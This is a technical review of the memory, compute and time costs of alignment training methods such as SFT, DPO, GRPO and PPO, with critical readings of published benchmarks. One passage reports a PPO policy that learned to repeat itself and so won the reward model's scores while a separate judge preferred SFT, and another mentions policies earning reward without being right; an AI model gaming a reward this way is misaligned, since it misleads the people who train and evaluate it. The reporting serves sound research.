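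Two of the library's examples, both for 0.5-billion-parameter models, give a rough idea of the difference. On eight GPUs, KTO takes half an hour with a dataset of about 14,000 examples, and GRPO takes about a day with about 103,000 mathematics problems. The GRPO run takes about 48 times as long, though its dataset is only about seven times larger. Longer answers may account for part of the remaining difference, so a reliable comparison would require measuring the methods on the same task.

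### How library defaults change the figures

TRL's DPO and KTO trainers load weights at 32 bits by default, not the 16 assumed in the calculation, although they do much of the arithmetic at 16. A trained parameter still takes 16 bytes: 4 for the weight, 4 for the gradient and 8 for Adam. A reference model loaded at 32 bits takes 4 bytes per parameter instead of 2, so DPO needs 30 GB rather than 27 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 140 GB rather than 126 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

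Hugging Face also shows how to load the policy in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. If nothing else in the setup keeps a 32-bit copy, the weight, the gradient and Adam's two averages then take 2 bytes each. That is 8 bytes per parameter, or 12 GB for the policy, half of what it needs at 32 bits. But near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. At the trainer's default learning rate of 0.000001, most updates would be too small to reach the next value and would be rounded away, so the run would hardly change the model. LoRA is a safer way to save memory, provided that the small added matrices stay at 32 bits.

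Gradient checkpointing is on by default in the DPO and GRPO trainers. Recomputing the activations adds about one forward pass, so a training pass takes $8NT$ instead of $6NT$. DPO then takes $20NT$ per pair and GRPO $14NT$ per answer. With checkpointing on both trained networks, PPO would take $24NT$ per rollout. Online methods may also add another $2NT$ by running the policy over each answer again after generating it to get exact probabilities, as the sample code in RLHF Book does.

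GRPO's most important default in TRL is $\beta=0$, which removes the KL penalty. TRL then does not load the reference model, and GRPO needs 27 GB with a reward model or 24 GB with a program as the reward. Raheja and Pochhi, by contrast, list GRPO among the methods that need a reference model. Hugging Face justifies its default with several recent studies, including work on training models to reason. In that setting a program can usually check the final answer, so the policy has fewer ways to earn reward without being right. A reward model trained on human preferences is easier to exploit, so 30 GB, which includes the reference model, is the better estimate for preference training.

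TRL now keeps its PPO trainer in the "experimental" module, so the PPO interface is likely to change more often than those of the other trainers.

The table uses the original assumptions of 16 bytes per trained parameter, 2 bytes per frozen parameter, and equal-sized networks, and it excludes memory for activations and cache. The LoRA columns assume 4-bit frozen weights and added matrices with 1% as many parameters as the model, and they treat PPO's value model the same way. The memory figures for constitutional training exclude the judge, which can run beforehand or elsewhere.

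| Method | Networks trained + frozen | 1.5B, full training | 7B, full training | 1.5B, LoRA at 4 bits | 7B, LoRA at 4 bits | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 + 0 | 24 GB | 112 GB | 1.0 GB | 4.6 GB | $6NT$ per answer |
| ORPO, SimPO | 1 + 0 | 24 GB | 112 GB | 1.0 GB | 4.6 GB | $12NT$ per pair |
| DPO | 1 + 1 | 27 GB | 126 GB | 1.0 GB | 4.6 GB | $16NT$ per pair |
| DPO, reference probabilities computed beforehand | 1 + 0 | 24 GB | 112 GB | 1.0 GB | 4.6 GB | $12NT$ per pair, plus $4NT$ once |
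| KTO | 1 + 1 | 27 GB | 126 GB | 1.0 GB | 4.6 GB | $12NT$ per labelled answer |
| GRPO | 1 + 2 | 30 GB | 140 GB | 1.7 GB | 8.1 GB | $12NT$ × group size |
| PPO | 2 + 2 | 54 GB | 252 GB | 2.7 GB | 12.7 GB | $20NT$ per rollout |
| Constitutional training: critique, revision and SFT | 1 + 0 | 24 GB | 112 GB | 1.0 GB | 4.6 GB | $12NT$ per prompt |
| Constitutional training: AI feedback and DPO | 1 + 1 | 27 GB | 126 GB | 1.0 GB | 4.6 GB | $20NT+4MT$ per pair |

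## Measured cost: PPO, LoRA and DPO on 7-billion-parameter models

Training a 7-billion-parameter policy takes a calculated 252 GB of memory with PPO and 126 GB with DPO, before activations. Published measurements rarely match these totals, because most researchers report memory for one GPU rather than the whole machine, and because activations can take more memory than the weights. The measurements discussed here cover SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO. For constitutional training at this size, a developer has to add up the compute and memory that each part needs.

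### Full PPO and PPO with LoRA on Llama 7B

The most detailed breakdown of PPO's memory use comes from *Efficient RLHF*, an older Microsoft study by Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023). They trained Llama 7B on Stack Exchange questions and answers, using one machine with eight 80 GB A100 GPUs and sequences of 800 tokens, including the prompt. The figures are per GPU, and Hydra-PPO is their own memory-saving method.

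| Method | Batch size | Model memory | Activations | Total memory | Inference per sample | Update per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (estimate) | 1 | 111.8 GB | 101.3 GB | 220 GB | not run | not run |
| PPO with LoRA | 1 | 53.2 GB | 12.5 GB | 68.0 GB | 17.23 s | 1.52 s |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 15.9 GB | 52.8 GB | 71.1 GB | 4.88 s | 1.59 s |

The 220 GB figure is an estimate. Full PPO did not fit on the machine, so Santacroce and colleagues ran it on OPT 1.3B, a smaller open model, and scaled up the result using the memory that PPO with LoRA needed.

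The estimate looks reassuringly close to the 252 GB from the byte count, but that is a coincidence. The 252 GB is for the whole machine and leaves out activations, whereas the 220 GB is for each of eight GPUs and is nearly half activations. The Microsoft team used ZeRO stage 1, which splits the optimiser's data across the GPUs but leaves every GPU with a full set of weights and gradients. A trained parameter then takes $2+2+12/8=5.5$ bytes per GPU instead of 16. Two trained and two frozen networks of 7 billion parameters come to

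$$2\times7\times5.5+2\times7\times2=105\text{ GB},$$

which is near the 111.8 GB in the table.

The estimate of 101.3 GB for full PPO's activations is harder to believe, because PPO with LoRA needed only 12.5 GB at the same batch size and sequence length. LoRA shouldn't reduce activation memory that much here, since the team added matrices to every linear layer, and each of those layers still has to save its input for the backward pass. The estimate probably includes temporary buffers, or else the scaling inflated it. It is good evidence that full PPO would not fit on an 80 GB card with this setup, but it is a poor basis for a budget.

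With LoRA, copies of the model take up most of the memory. Four 16-bit copies of a 7-billion-parameter model should take 56 GB, and the measured model memory was 53.2 GB.

Inference (generating and scoring the answer) took 92% of the time. At the memory speed assumed in the worked example, reading 14 GB of weights for each of 400 new tokens would take 2.8 seconds. The measured time was about six times that. Scoring explains a little of the difference, but the generation software probably also ran far below the hardware's limit.

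### One base model in four roles

Switching off the policy's LoRA matrices recovers the reference model, so the two can share one set of weights. Santacroce and colleagues call this "Dynamic LoRA" and do the same with the value model, which becomes the reward model again when its matrices are off. They report that sharing weights between the value and reward models saves about 20% of memory, as expected from removing one 14 GB copy out of 68 GB.

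Two base models then remain, one that writes and one that scores. Hydra-RLHF merges them into a single network with two output layers. One layer predicts tokens and the other gives a reward. An initial stage trains both at once:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x,y_w)+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_R(x,y_w,y_l)$$

with $\gamma$ usually at 0.1. During PPO, the code attaches two sets of LoRA matrices to this network and switches between them:

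| Role | LoRA matrices | Output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | policy set | tokens |
| Reference model | off | tokens |
| Value model | value set | reward |
| Reward model | off | reward |

Model memory fell from 53.2 GB to 15.9 GB. The team also tried sharing one set of LoRA matrices between both trained roles, which saved another 1.6 GB but made training unstable and the answers worse.

Hydra-PPO cut the time per sample by 65%, from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds, but only because the team used the freed memory for a larger batch. Generating and scoring four answers together took about 19.5 seconds, only slightly longer than the 17.2 seconds for one. The update time per sample did not fall. Sharing weights therefore speeds up PPO only if the developer uses the freed memory to generate more answers at once.

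The recipe has two requirements that the table doesn't show. The joint stage needs preference pairs, so SFT data with a single good answer per prompt isn't enough. Santacroce and colleagues also trained all the weights in both the joint stage and the standard SFT stage, because they found LoRA weaker there. A developer who follows the recipe exactly still needs a machine that can fully train a 7-billion-parameter model before PPO begins.

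### Sharing hurt the 1.3-billion-parameter model

To compare quality, the team had GPT-4 grade 500 answers per method on each dataset, then calculated each method's expected win rate from its wins and ties against all the others. For Llama 7B, averaged over four datasets, SFT reached 48.6%, PPO with LoRA 50.7% and Hydra-PPO 55.5%. For OPT 1.3B, on two datasets, PPO with LoRA scored higher than Hydra-PPO, at 56.6% against 52.3%.

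Santacroce and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a small model lacks the capacity to be both a language model and a reward model. Before any reinforcement learning, the jointly trained 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 43.5%, against 49.1% for ordinary SFT. PPO then improved the shared model slightly more than the separate one. The harm therefore came from joint training, which fits the capacity explanation but also fits a badly chosen $\gamma$ or learning rate. Nearly all of the harm appeared on one dataset of assistant conversations, where PPO with LoRA beat Hydra-PPO by 52.0% to 33.6%. The two were level on the other dataset.

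There is little reason to risk merging the base models in a 1.3-billion-parameter setup. Dynamic LoRA alone reduces the setup to two base models, which take 5.2 GB at 16 bits, and merging them saves only another 2.6 GB.

The resources measured for a single PPO run can also understate the total needed if the first run fails. On the Stack Exchange data, the reward model scored the answers from PPO with LoRA above the SFT answers in 89.8% of comparisons, while GPT-4's judgments slightly favored the SFT answers. The policy had learned to repeat itself, and several more attempts didn't fix the problem. Hydra-PPO avoided it on that dataset.

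### Training on 40 GB cards

In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues at Amazon (2024) trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on eight A100s with 40 GB each. Even with LoRA at rank 8, they had to store both the policy and the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model at 8 bits. They count three models in memory rather than four, presumably because their software attached the value model to the policy as an extra output layer. Three 16-bit copies would take about 42 GB, more than one card holds even before activations. They conclude that PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model is infeasible with one or two moderate GPUs.

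The alternative from Khaki and colleagues moves generation out of the training loop. The SFT model writes 16 answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and every pair of answers whose scores differ enough becomes training data for DPO. The developer can unload the reward model before DPO starts, and Khaki and colleagues say the method remains viable on one or two moderate GPUs.

It saves memory but requires more generation than PPO. The SFT model wrote about 165,000 answers for 10,300 prompts, whereas the PPO runs converged within 200 steps of 64 answers each, or 12,800 answers at most. Any machine can generate the SFT model's answers in large batches, and later runs can reuse them, unlike PPO's rollouts.

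The extra generation seems to have been worth the added compute. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers with those of a fixed older model, the SFT model won 60.2% of comparisons, DPO on the dataset's original pairs won 65.3%, and PPO won 69.2%. The new method won between 73.8% and 79.7%, depending on the minimum score difference required within each pair. Standard errors were around 2.5 points, so it is unclear whether PPO is better than ordinary DPO.

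DPO with LoRA is much easier to fit in memory. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) reports more than 300 experiments on four 7-billion-parameter models: LLaMA-1, Mistral-7b and an instruction-tuned version of each. Every run used a single 40 GB A100 and lasted 700 steps with a batch size of 16, or 11,200 examples. SFT took about 15 minutes on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and 20 minutes on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences. DPO took about 60 minutes on BeaverTails and 90 minutes on HH-RLHF.

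DPO was therefore 4 to 4.5 times slower than SFT, compared with a calculated factor of about 3 with LoRA. The calculation assumes that both methods use the GPU equally well, but DPO may lose more time to padding.

The same experiments show that running DPO on a model fresh from pre-training, without SFT, can make it more toxic. On a toxicity test where higher is better, DPO on the "helpful" half of BeaverTails took Mistral-7b from 1.3 to −9.4, while the same data improved the instruction-tuned version from 1.3 to 2.2. SFT takes only a quarter of an hour at this scale, so it seems worth doing first.

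### GPU-hours since 2025

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports training times for DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on two H100 GPUs. SFT took about one hour and DPO took four. For the reinforcement-learning route, the reward model took four hours to train and GRPO took ten. Including SFT, the totals were about five hours for DPO and fifteen for reinforcement learning.

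*TUR-DPO* (2026) measured the compute needed to reach a 65% win rate on HH-RLHF, rather than the compute for a fixed amount of training. On eight 80 GB A100s, DPO took 48 GPU-hours and PPO took 67, including rollouts. This stopping rule probably explains part of the difference from the threefold gap above, because a method that learns more from each example can make up for slower steps by needing fewer of them. The papers also used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, so neither ratio applies to DPO and RLHF in general.

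The ratio of DPO to SFT training time varies less. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of whether models can extract information they can recognise, estimates 11.0 hours for three passes of SFT and 32.6 hours for DPO, both with LoRA on one H100. This ratio of 3.0 is close to the one calculated by counting operations. The GRPO runs in the same project used four H100s.

*Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the fullest figures for GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 900 steps on eight H200s would take an estimated 151.7 GPU-hours, extrapolated from the first 100 steps. Each step generated 512 answers, so the full run would generate about 460,000.

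| Source | Hardware | SFT, GPU-hours | DPO, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* | one 40 GB A100 | 0.25–0.33 | 1–1.5 | none |
| *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* | two H100s | 2 | 8 | 28 (GRPO and reward model) |
| *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* | one H100 | 11.0 | 32.6 | not given |
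| *TUR-DPO* | eight 80 GB A100s | not given | 48 | 67 (PPO) |
| *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* | eight H200s | none | none | 151.7 (GRPO) |

DPO's cost varies almost fiftyfold from row to row, far more than it differs from PPO's in any single row. The amount of data, the length of the answers and the stopping point affect cost more than the choice of algorithm.

Model size is also an imperfect guide to training time. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a GRPO run took an average of 0.52 hours for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.52 for Qwen3-4B. But Llama-3.2-3B took 0.70 hours, less than Qwen3-1.7B, which is about half its size. Answer length is one likely reason. *RPO* (2026) found that GRPO generated more tokens per answer with a 1.5-billion-parameter model than with a 7-billion-parameter one.

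These figures cover only successful runs. The published lie-detector experiments took about 2,800 H100-hours, and development had taken another 15,000. DPO's shorter runs are an advantage during development, because three fit in the time of one reinforcement-learning run. Some reinforcement-learning compute can be shared across runs, though. When the researchers changed only $\beta$, they reused the SFT and reward models and repeated just the GRPO stage.

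### What newer software has changed

Generation has become much faster per answer. The Qwen2.5-7B run processed seven answers a second on eight GPUs, or about 1.1 GPU-seconds per answer, while PPO with LoRA needed 18.75 seconds in 2023 and Hydra-PPO needed 6.47. Better software accounts for only part of the improvement, because an H200 is considerably faster than an A100, GRPO trains no value model, and the answers weren't necessarily the same length. But a system that generates hundreds of answers per step does exploit the same effect that Hydra-PPO showed with four.

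*Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025), citing earlier work, attributes more than 70% of training time to generating rollouts. On a 7-billion-parameter model, its method reached GRPO's best accuracy with 4.9 times fewer rollouts, and training was 4.2 times faster. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) instead shortened GRPO's update phase by 7 to 21% and reduced its peak memory by 21 to 24%. If updates take 30% of a run, a 21% saving there would shorten the whole run by only about 6%.

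Reinforcement learning can now run on a few GPUs or even one, contrary to the 2023 advice that it needs a rack of large cards. *DART-ES* (2026) ran GRPO, with and without LoRA, on four 32 GiB GPUs. The software moved weights, activations and optimiser statistics into the computer's main memory when the GPUs did not need them. This reduces GPU memory use, but the data still takes up main memory, and moving it back and forth takes time. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) reports GRPO on a single 141 GB H200, using TRL without the KL penalty and with only 16 answers per step.

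Other figures are well above the count. For the Qwen2.5-7B run, the policy and reference model need 126 GB, or about 16 GB per GPU if the software splits them evenly over eight. The measured peak was 88.9 GiB per GPU (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). Activations, output scores and working space for generation probably make up most of the difference. The same run "reserved" 101.2 GiB, because the training software keeps memory it has allocated but isn't using. The larger number is the safer one to plan for when choosing a card, although the software can sometimes run with less.

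A published memory requirement may also reflect the setup more than the method. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that DPO's frozen reference model exceeded the memory of its single-GPU setup, especially for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the experiments used LoRA on a 40 GB A100. Two 16-bit copies of that model take 32 GB, but Dynamic LoRA needs only one 16 GB copy, which could fit on a 24 GB consumer card if sequences are short.

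### Energy

Energy figures are scarcer and less comparable. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) reports that DPO on a 7-billion-parameter medical model used 11.34 kilowatts for 6.27 hours, or 71 kilowatt-hours. This is an estimate based on the H100's rated power and how busy the GPUs were, not a meter reading. At the A100's rated 400 watts, the GPU-hours in *TUR-DPO* come to about 19 kilowatt-hours for DPO and 27 for PPO, excluding cooling and the rest of the machine.

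Rated power gives a rougher estimate of energy use for reinforcement learning than for DPO, because GPUs draw different amounts of power when generating text or waiting for one another than when doing dense arithmetic. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures every allocated GPU through generation, training, weight transfer and waiting. It also proposes lowering the clock speed in phases limited by memory or waiting, where a faster clock would speed up the work only slightly. A fair comparison of DPO and GRPO would need such measurements for both methods on the same model, including the reward model's training.

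## A controlled comparison of eight algorithms from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Separately trained models are hard to compare on quality or cost because their data, hardware and stopping points differ. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tried to remove these differences by running every method through the same software, OXRL, on one family of models. The project took about 240 training runs and 235 H100-hours, or roughly $705 at rental prices, so a small team could afford to repeat it.

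The eight methods in the main comparison are SFT, four offline preference methods (DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO) and three online variants of GRPO. The comparison leaves out constitutional training. It also leaves out PPO, which OXRL includes, so it can't show whether classical RLHF is better than DPO.

### Shared code, but not quite shared data

Li started from the Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The data came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing.

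Every run used a learning rate of 0.000001, an effective batch of eight prompts, and three passes over 400 small batches. If each small batch held one prompt, as the settings indicate, an SFT or DPO run processed 1,200 examples and updated the weights 150 times. Adam usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each update, so this very light training could have moved few weights by more than 0.00015.

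The four offline preference methods learned from pairs of answers generated by the model, whereas SFT learned from GSM8K's worked solutions. A difference in results between DPO and KTO in this study therefore reflects the loss function, but a difference between DPO and SFT also reflects the source of the training answers.

### Scores by model size

The table gives the percentage of test problems each model answered correctly, counting only answers in the required format. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, and the others trained all the weights. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are the online methods. SGRPO calculates its loss token by token, as the GRPO formula in the worked example does. Li classes GSPO and CISPO as sentence-level variants.

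| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | not run | not run |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | not run | not run |

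At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat SFT by 3.6 points and DPO by 8.9. SGRPO took 84 minutes on two H100s (2.8 GPU-hours), compared with 0.23 GPU-hours for SFT and 0.33 for DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, SGRPO took 6.1 GPU-hours and scored slightly below DPO, which took four minutes on one GPU.

Li suggests that the 1.5-billion-parameter model produces enough correct solutions for online training to build on, and a rough calculation supports this. SGRPO sampled four answers per problem. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a group of four wrong answers provides no learning signal. The 0.5-billion-parameter model started with a success rate of 19.6%, so if all problems were equally hard, about 42% of its groups would contain no correct answer. At 1.5 billion parameters, the figure would be about 22%.

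Online training also had the worst failures, so the choice of online algorithm matters. CISPO severely degraded both models, with 73 to 85% of its probability ratios clipped. GSPO scored 12.6 points below SGRPO at 0.5 billion parameters and about 18 points below it at 1.5 billion, although the larger model's GSPO and CISPO scores come from checkpoints saved after the first pass.

The offline methods differed less in time than their operation counts predict. DPO should need about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per prompt as SFT, but at 1.5 billion parameters DPO took 20 minutes and SFT took 14. SimPO also took 14 minutes, even though it processes two answers for every prompt. In runs this short, fixed overhead such as loading the model probably hides much of the difference.

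### Format accounts for much of the 3-billion-parameter result

The 3-billion-parameter starting model scores lower on school mathematics in the table than the 0.5-billion-parameter one because it mostly gave its answers in the wrong form. Its score of 10.7% comes from strict matching, which counts an answer only if the model writes it in the expected pattern. It scored 62.9% under flexible matching, which searches the text for a number and usually takes the last one.

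Li reports both scores for some of the runs. The values at 3 billion parameters come from an earlier set of runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Method | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | not given |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | not run | not run | 81.4 | 83.1 |
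| KTO | not given | not given | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 3 billion parameters, SFT raised the score by 7 points under strict matching but lowered it by nearly 19 under flexible matching. DPO lowered the flexible score by 20 points and SimPO by 22. Either training made the models worse at arithmetic, or it changed how they end an answer so that the flexible rule picks up the wrong number. A developer would want to read some of the outputs before trusting either score.

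DPO's gain between the smaller size and 7 billion parameters also shrinks, from 67 points under strict matching to 42 under flexible matching. Most of those 42 points can't be due to DPO, because the untrained 7-billion-parameter model already answers three-quarters of the problems in the right format.

### Does size reverse the ranking?

Li's most striking claim is that the ranking of the methods reverses as models grow. SimPO is the worst offline method at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters, while SFT ranks first at 1.5 and 3 billion but last at 7 billion.

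SimPO's first place is the weaker half of this claim, because SimPO drops to fourth under flexible matching, behind DPO, IPO and KTO. But flexible matching also makes errors. If a model gives the right answer in the right form and then mentions another number, strict matching correctly accepts the answer and flexible matching wrongly rejects it. Crediting each model with the higher of its two scores is fairer, since it solved at least that many problems. SimPO then has 85.8% and DPO 85.0%, a difference of 11 problems out of 1,319. The sampling error on a score near 85% is about one point, so this test can't show which is better.

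SFT's fall in the ranking is better supported, because SFT comes last at 7 billion parameters under both rules. But the data may be the cause. A model that solves a third of the problems can learn a lot from GSM8K's worked solutions, while one that already solves three-quarters can learn very little. The preference methods used each model's own answers, which were presumably better in the larger models.

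LoRA is another possible cause, since every 7-billion-parameter run used it. Li repeated three methods with LoRA at 3 billion parameters, and SFT scored 18.0%, DPO 16.0% and SimPO 6.9%, the same order as with full training. So LoRA doesn't reverse the ranking by itself. The paper calls this a 2×2 factorial design, but it lacks full training at 7 billion parameters, which wouldn't fit on the single 80 GB GPU available for each offline run. The strict scores at 3 billion parameters are also so low that they could easily hide an effect of LoRA on mathematics.

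The training times also cast doubt on whether model size caused the change in ranking. With LoRA, the 3-billion-parameter runs took 12 to 13 minutes and the 7-billion-parameter runs took 330 to 460. A model with 2.3 times as many parameters should not take more than 25 times as long on the same amount of data. The software may have been moving data in and out of GPU memory, or the larger model may have trained on many more examples. In the second case, the longer training could explain the change in ranking.

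The test prompts also varied with model size. They included no worked examples before each question for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and eight for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models.

### SimPO's unusual settings

SimPO's poor scores at small sizes may be due more to its settings than to its loss. Li used $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of $\gamma=0.5$. To reach that margin, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by $0.5/0.1=5$. Its tokens would have to be about 150 times as probable on average, which practically never happens. The worked example, with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.4$, required a difference of only 0.2.

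This matters because of how the loss weights the pairs. The weight of a pair in the gradient is

$$\sigma\big(\gamma-\beta\times\text{lead}\big),$$

which is 0.62 when the two answers are level and still 0.60 when the winner leads by 1. With these settings SimPO pushes almost equally hard on every pair, however well the policy already ranks it, and so loses most of the weighting that helps to keep DPO stable. The settings can't explain everything, because the same ones gave the highest strict score at 7 billion parameters. But the results are thin evidence that SimPO is unsuitable for small models.

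Using the same settings for every method is a problem for the whole comparison. If the best learning rate differs between methods, giving all of them 0.000001 favours whichever method that rate suits best. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes from one family over a dense grid of DPO settings and found that the results depend strongly on the learning rate and $\beta$. The settings with the lowest validation loss often did not do best on benchmarks, and Mahadik concludes that developers have to tune DPO for the particular model, dataset and goal.

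### Twenty versions of DPO

Researchers have published many modified DPO losses, usually claiming to beat the original. Li tested standard DPO and 19 variants on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each with five random seeds, for 100 runs in total.

If none of the 19 alternatives really differs from DPO, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance that at least one does so is about 62%, assuming the comparisons are independent. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each difference needs a p-value below $0.05/19\approx0.0026$ to count.

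No loss beat DPO's average of 49.8% by this standard. ORPO scored highest at 53.9% ($p=0.013$), followed by DPOP, another modified loss, at 53.6% ($p=0.019$). Both differences would have been significant without the correction. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

Li concludes that changing the loss improves scores by about 1 point and that developers can safely use standard DPO. The experiment is too small to show that. Li says five seeds are enough to detect a 1-point difference with 80% probability, but DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. If both groups vary that much, the true difference would have to be nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected significance threshold. The test therefore makes a very large improvement unlikely but doesn't settle whether ORPO's 4-point difference is real. ORPO's loss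 includes the SFT loss, which may be why it scored within half a point of SFT.

During the project, Li discovered that the software ignored the chosen seed when it shuffled the data, so supposedly independent runs of the offline methods were identical. Repeating the five offline and SFT comparisons at 1.5 billion parameters after a fix left their order unchanged, but changed DPO's score from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. The published 7-billion-parameter scores for SFT, DPO and SimPO still show no variation between seeds, which suggests that they come from before the fix.

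The test of 20 losses is harder to interpret. The paper states that 12 of them ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds, yet the accuracy of each one varies between seeds. Identical models that always choose the most probable token should give nearly identical answers. This discrepancy is unexplained, which makes the p-values less trustworthy.

The corrected runs also show that a single run can establish little. Two seeds of DPO at 3 billion parameters scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a gap as large as ORPO's lead over DPO.

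### Flat scores on other benchmarks

Li also gave the trained models three general tests: ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). At 1.5 billion parameters, the starting model averaged 59.3% and the trained models between 59.0% and 59.5%. At 7 billion, the starting model averaged 68.9% and the trained ones between 68.4% and 69.1%.

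These results are good evidence that light training on mathematics did not damage what the models already knew, but they don't show which method is more robust. A test of distribution shift has to require what the model learned in training. Here the models learned to solve GSM8K problems and write the answers in a certain form, and the general tests require neither. They are multiple-choice tests on which the software compares the probabilities of the given options, so the format of a written answer can't affect the score. Any method that barely changes the weights would leave these scores nearly unchanged.

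On MATH, a harder test of 5,000 competition problems, five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, although their GSM8K scores ranged from 38.7% to 58.0%. Li points out that SimPO rose to second and SGRPO fell to fourth, but the order is probably luck, because the whole range is smaller than the sampling error of one score, about 0.6 points. SGRPO's lead on GSM8K did not carry over to these harder problems, which fits Li's view that much of the lead came from learning to present answers properly.

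### Experiments with preferences instead of mathematics

Mathematics scores may not predict how well a method learns human preferences. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) compared preference losses on general instructions, using the same 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each model took about eight hours to train on a 48 GB GPU. GPT-4 Turbo then judged its responses to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

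Such judges tend to prefer long answers, so the test also has a length-controlled score, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| DPO-hinge | 34.6% | 16.4% |
| AOT | 35.9% | 15.0% |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.0% | 17.1% |

DPO-hinge stops updating the model on a pair once the winner leads by a fixed margin. AOT sorts the winners' scores and the losers' scores separately across a batch, then compares the two lists, so it doesn't depend on individual pairs. APO-hinge-zero, which Yao and colleagues designed, separately raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, each up to a margin.

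DPO raised the plain win rate by 1.5 points and lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.4. Most likely, it mainly taught the model to write more. Yao and colleagues suggest that very small models learn simple rules such as "longer is better" because they lack the capacity to learn subtler ones. They didn't train a larger model for comparison, so this explanation remains a guess.

They also claim that changing the loss can significantly improve small models, which is more than their results support. The win rates have standard deviations of about 1.7 points, so the new method's 3.1-point lead over the untrained model is only suggestive, and its length-controlled lead of 0.7 points is well within the noise. They argue that the hinge helps by ignoring easy pairs, in which the longer answer tends to win, so that training concentrates on harder ones. This conflicts with their finding that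 the small model rarely reached the margin with $\beta=0.1$, which means that most pairs, including easy ones, kept contributing throughout training.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that DPO may add almost nothing when data is very scarce.

The study trained a small model to write sonnets and scored them by their character overlap with real ones. After SFT on the full set of 131 sonnets, DPO on pairs built from the same poems raised the score by 0.19, to 41.94. Holding back half the poems for DPO gave a slightly larger gain of 0.28, but the final score was only 41.74, about the same as SFT alone on the full set. Making 325 pairs from 65 prompts didn't help. With so few examples, a developer may do better to use them all for SFT.

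### A larger benchmark that includes PPO

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, supply two things missing from OXRL: PPO and a search for good settings. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful, harmless answers in chat. Each algorithm got the same computing budget, which covered three values for each of three settings. The project took more than 3,500 runs and 30,000 hours on TPUs, Google's AI chips. (The abstract counts seventeen algorithms, while the table of results has eighteen.)

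These are some of the win rates against the SFT model, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, online | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

REINFORCE is an older, simpler relative of PPO. It raises the probability of answers with above-average reward and does no clipping. Best-of-N cloning samples several answers and trains the model to imitate the best one.

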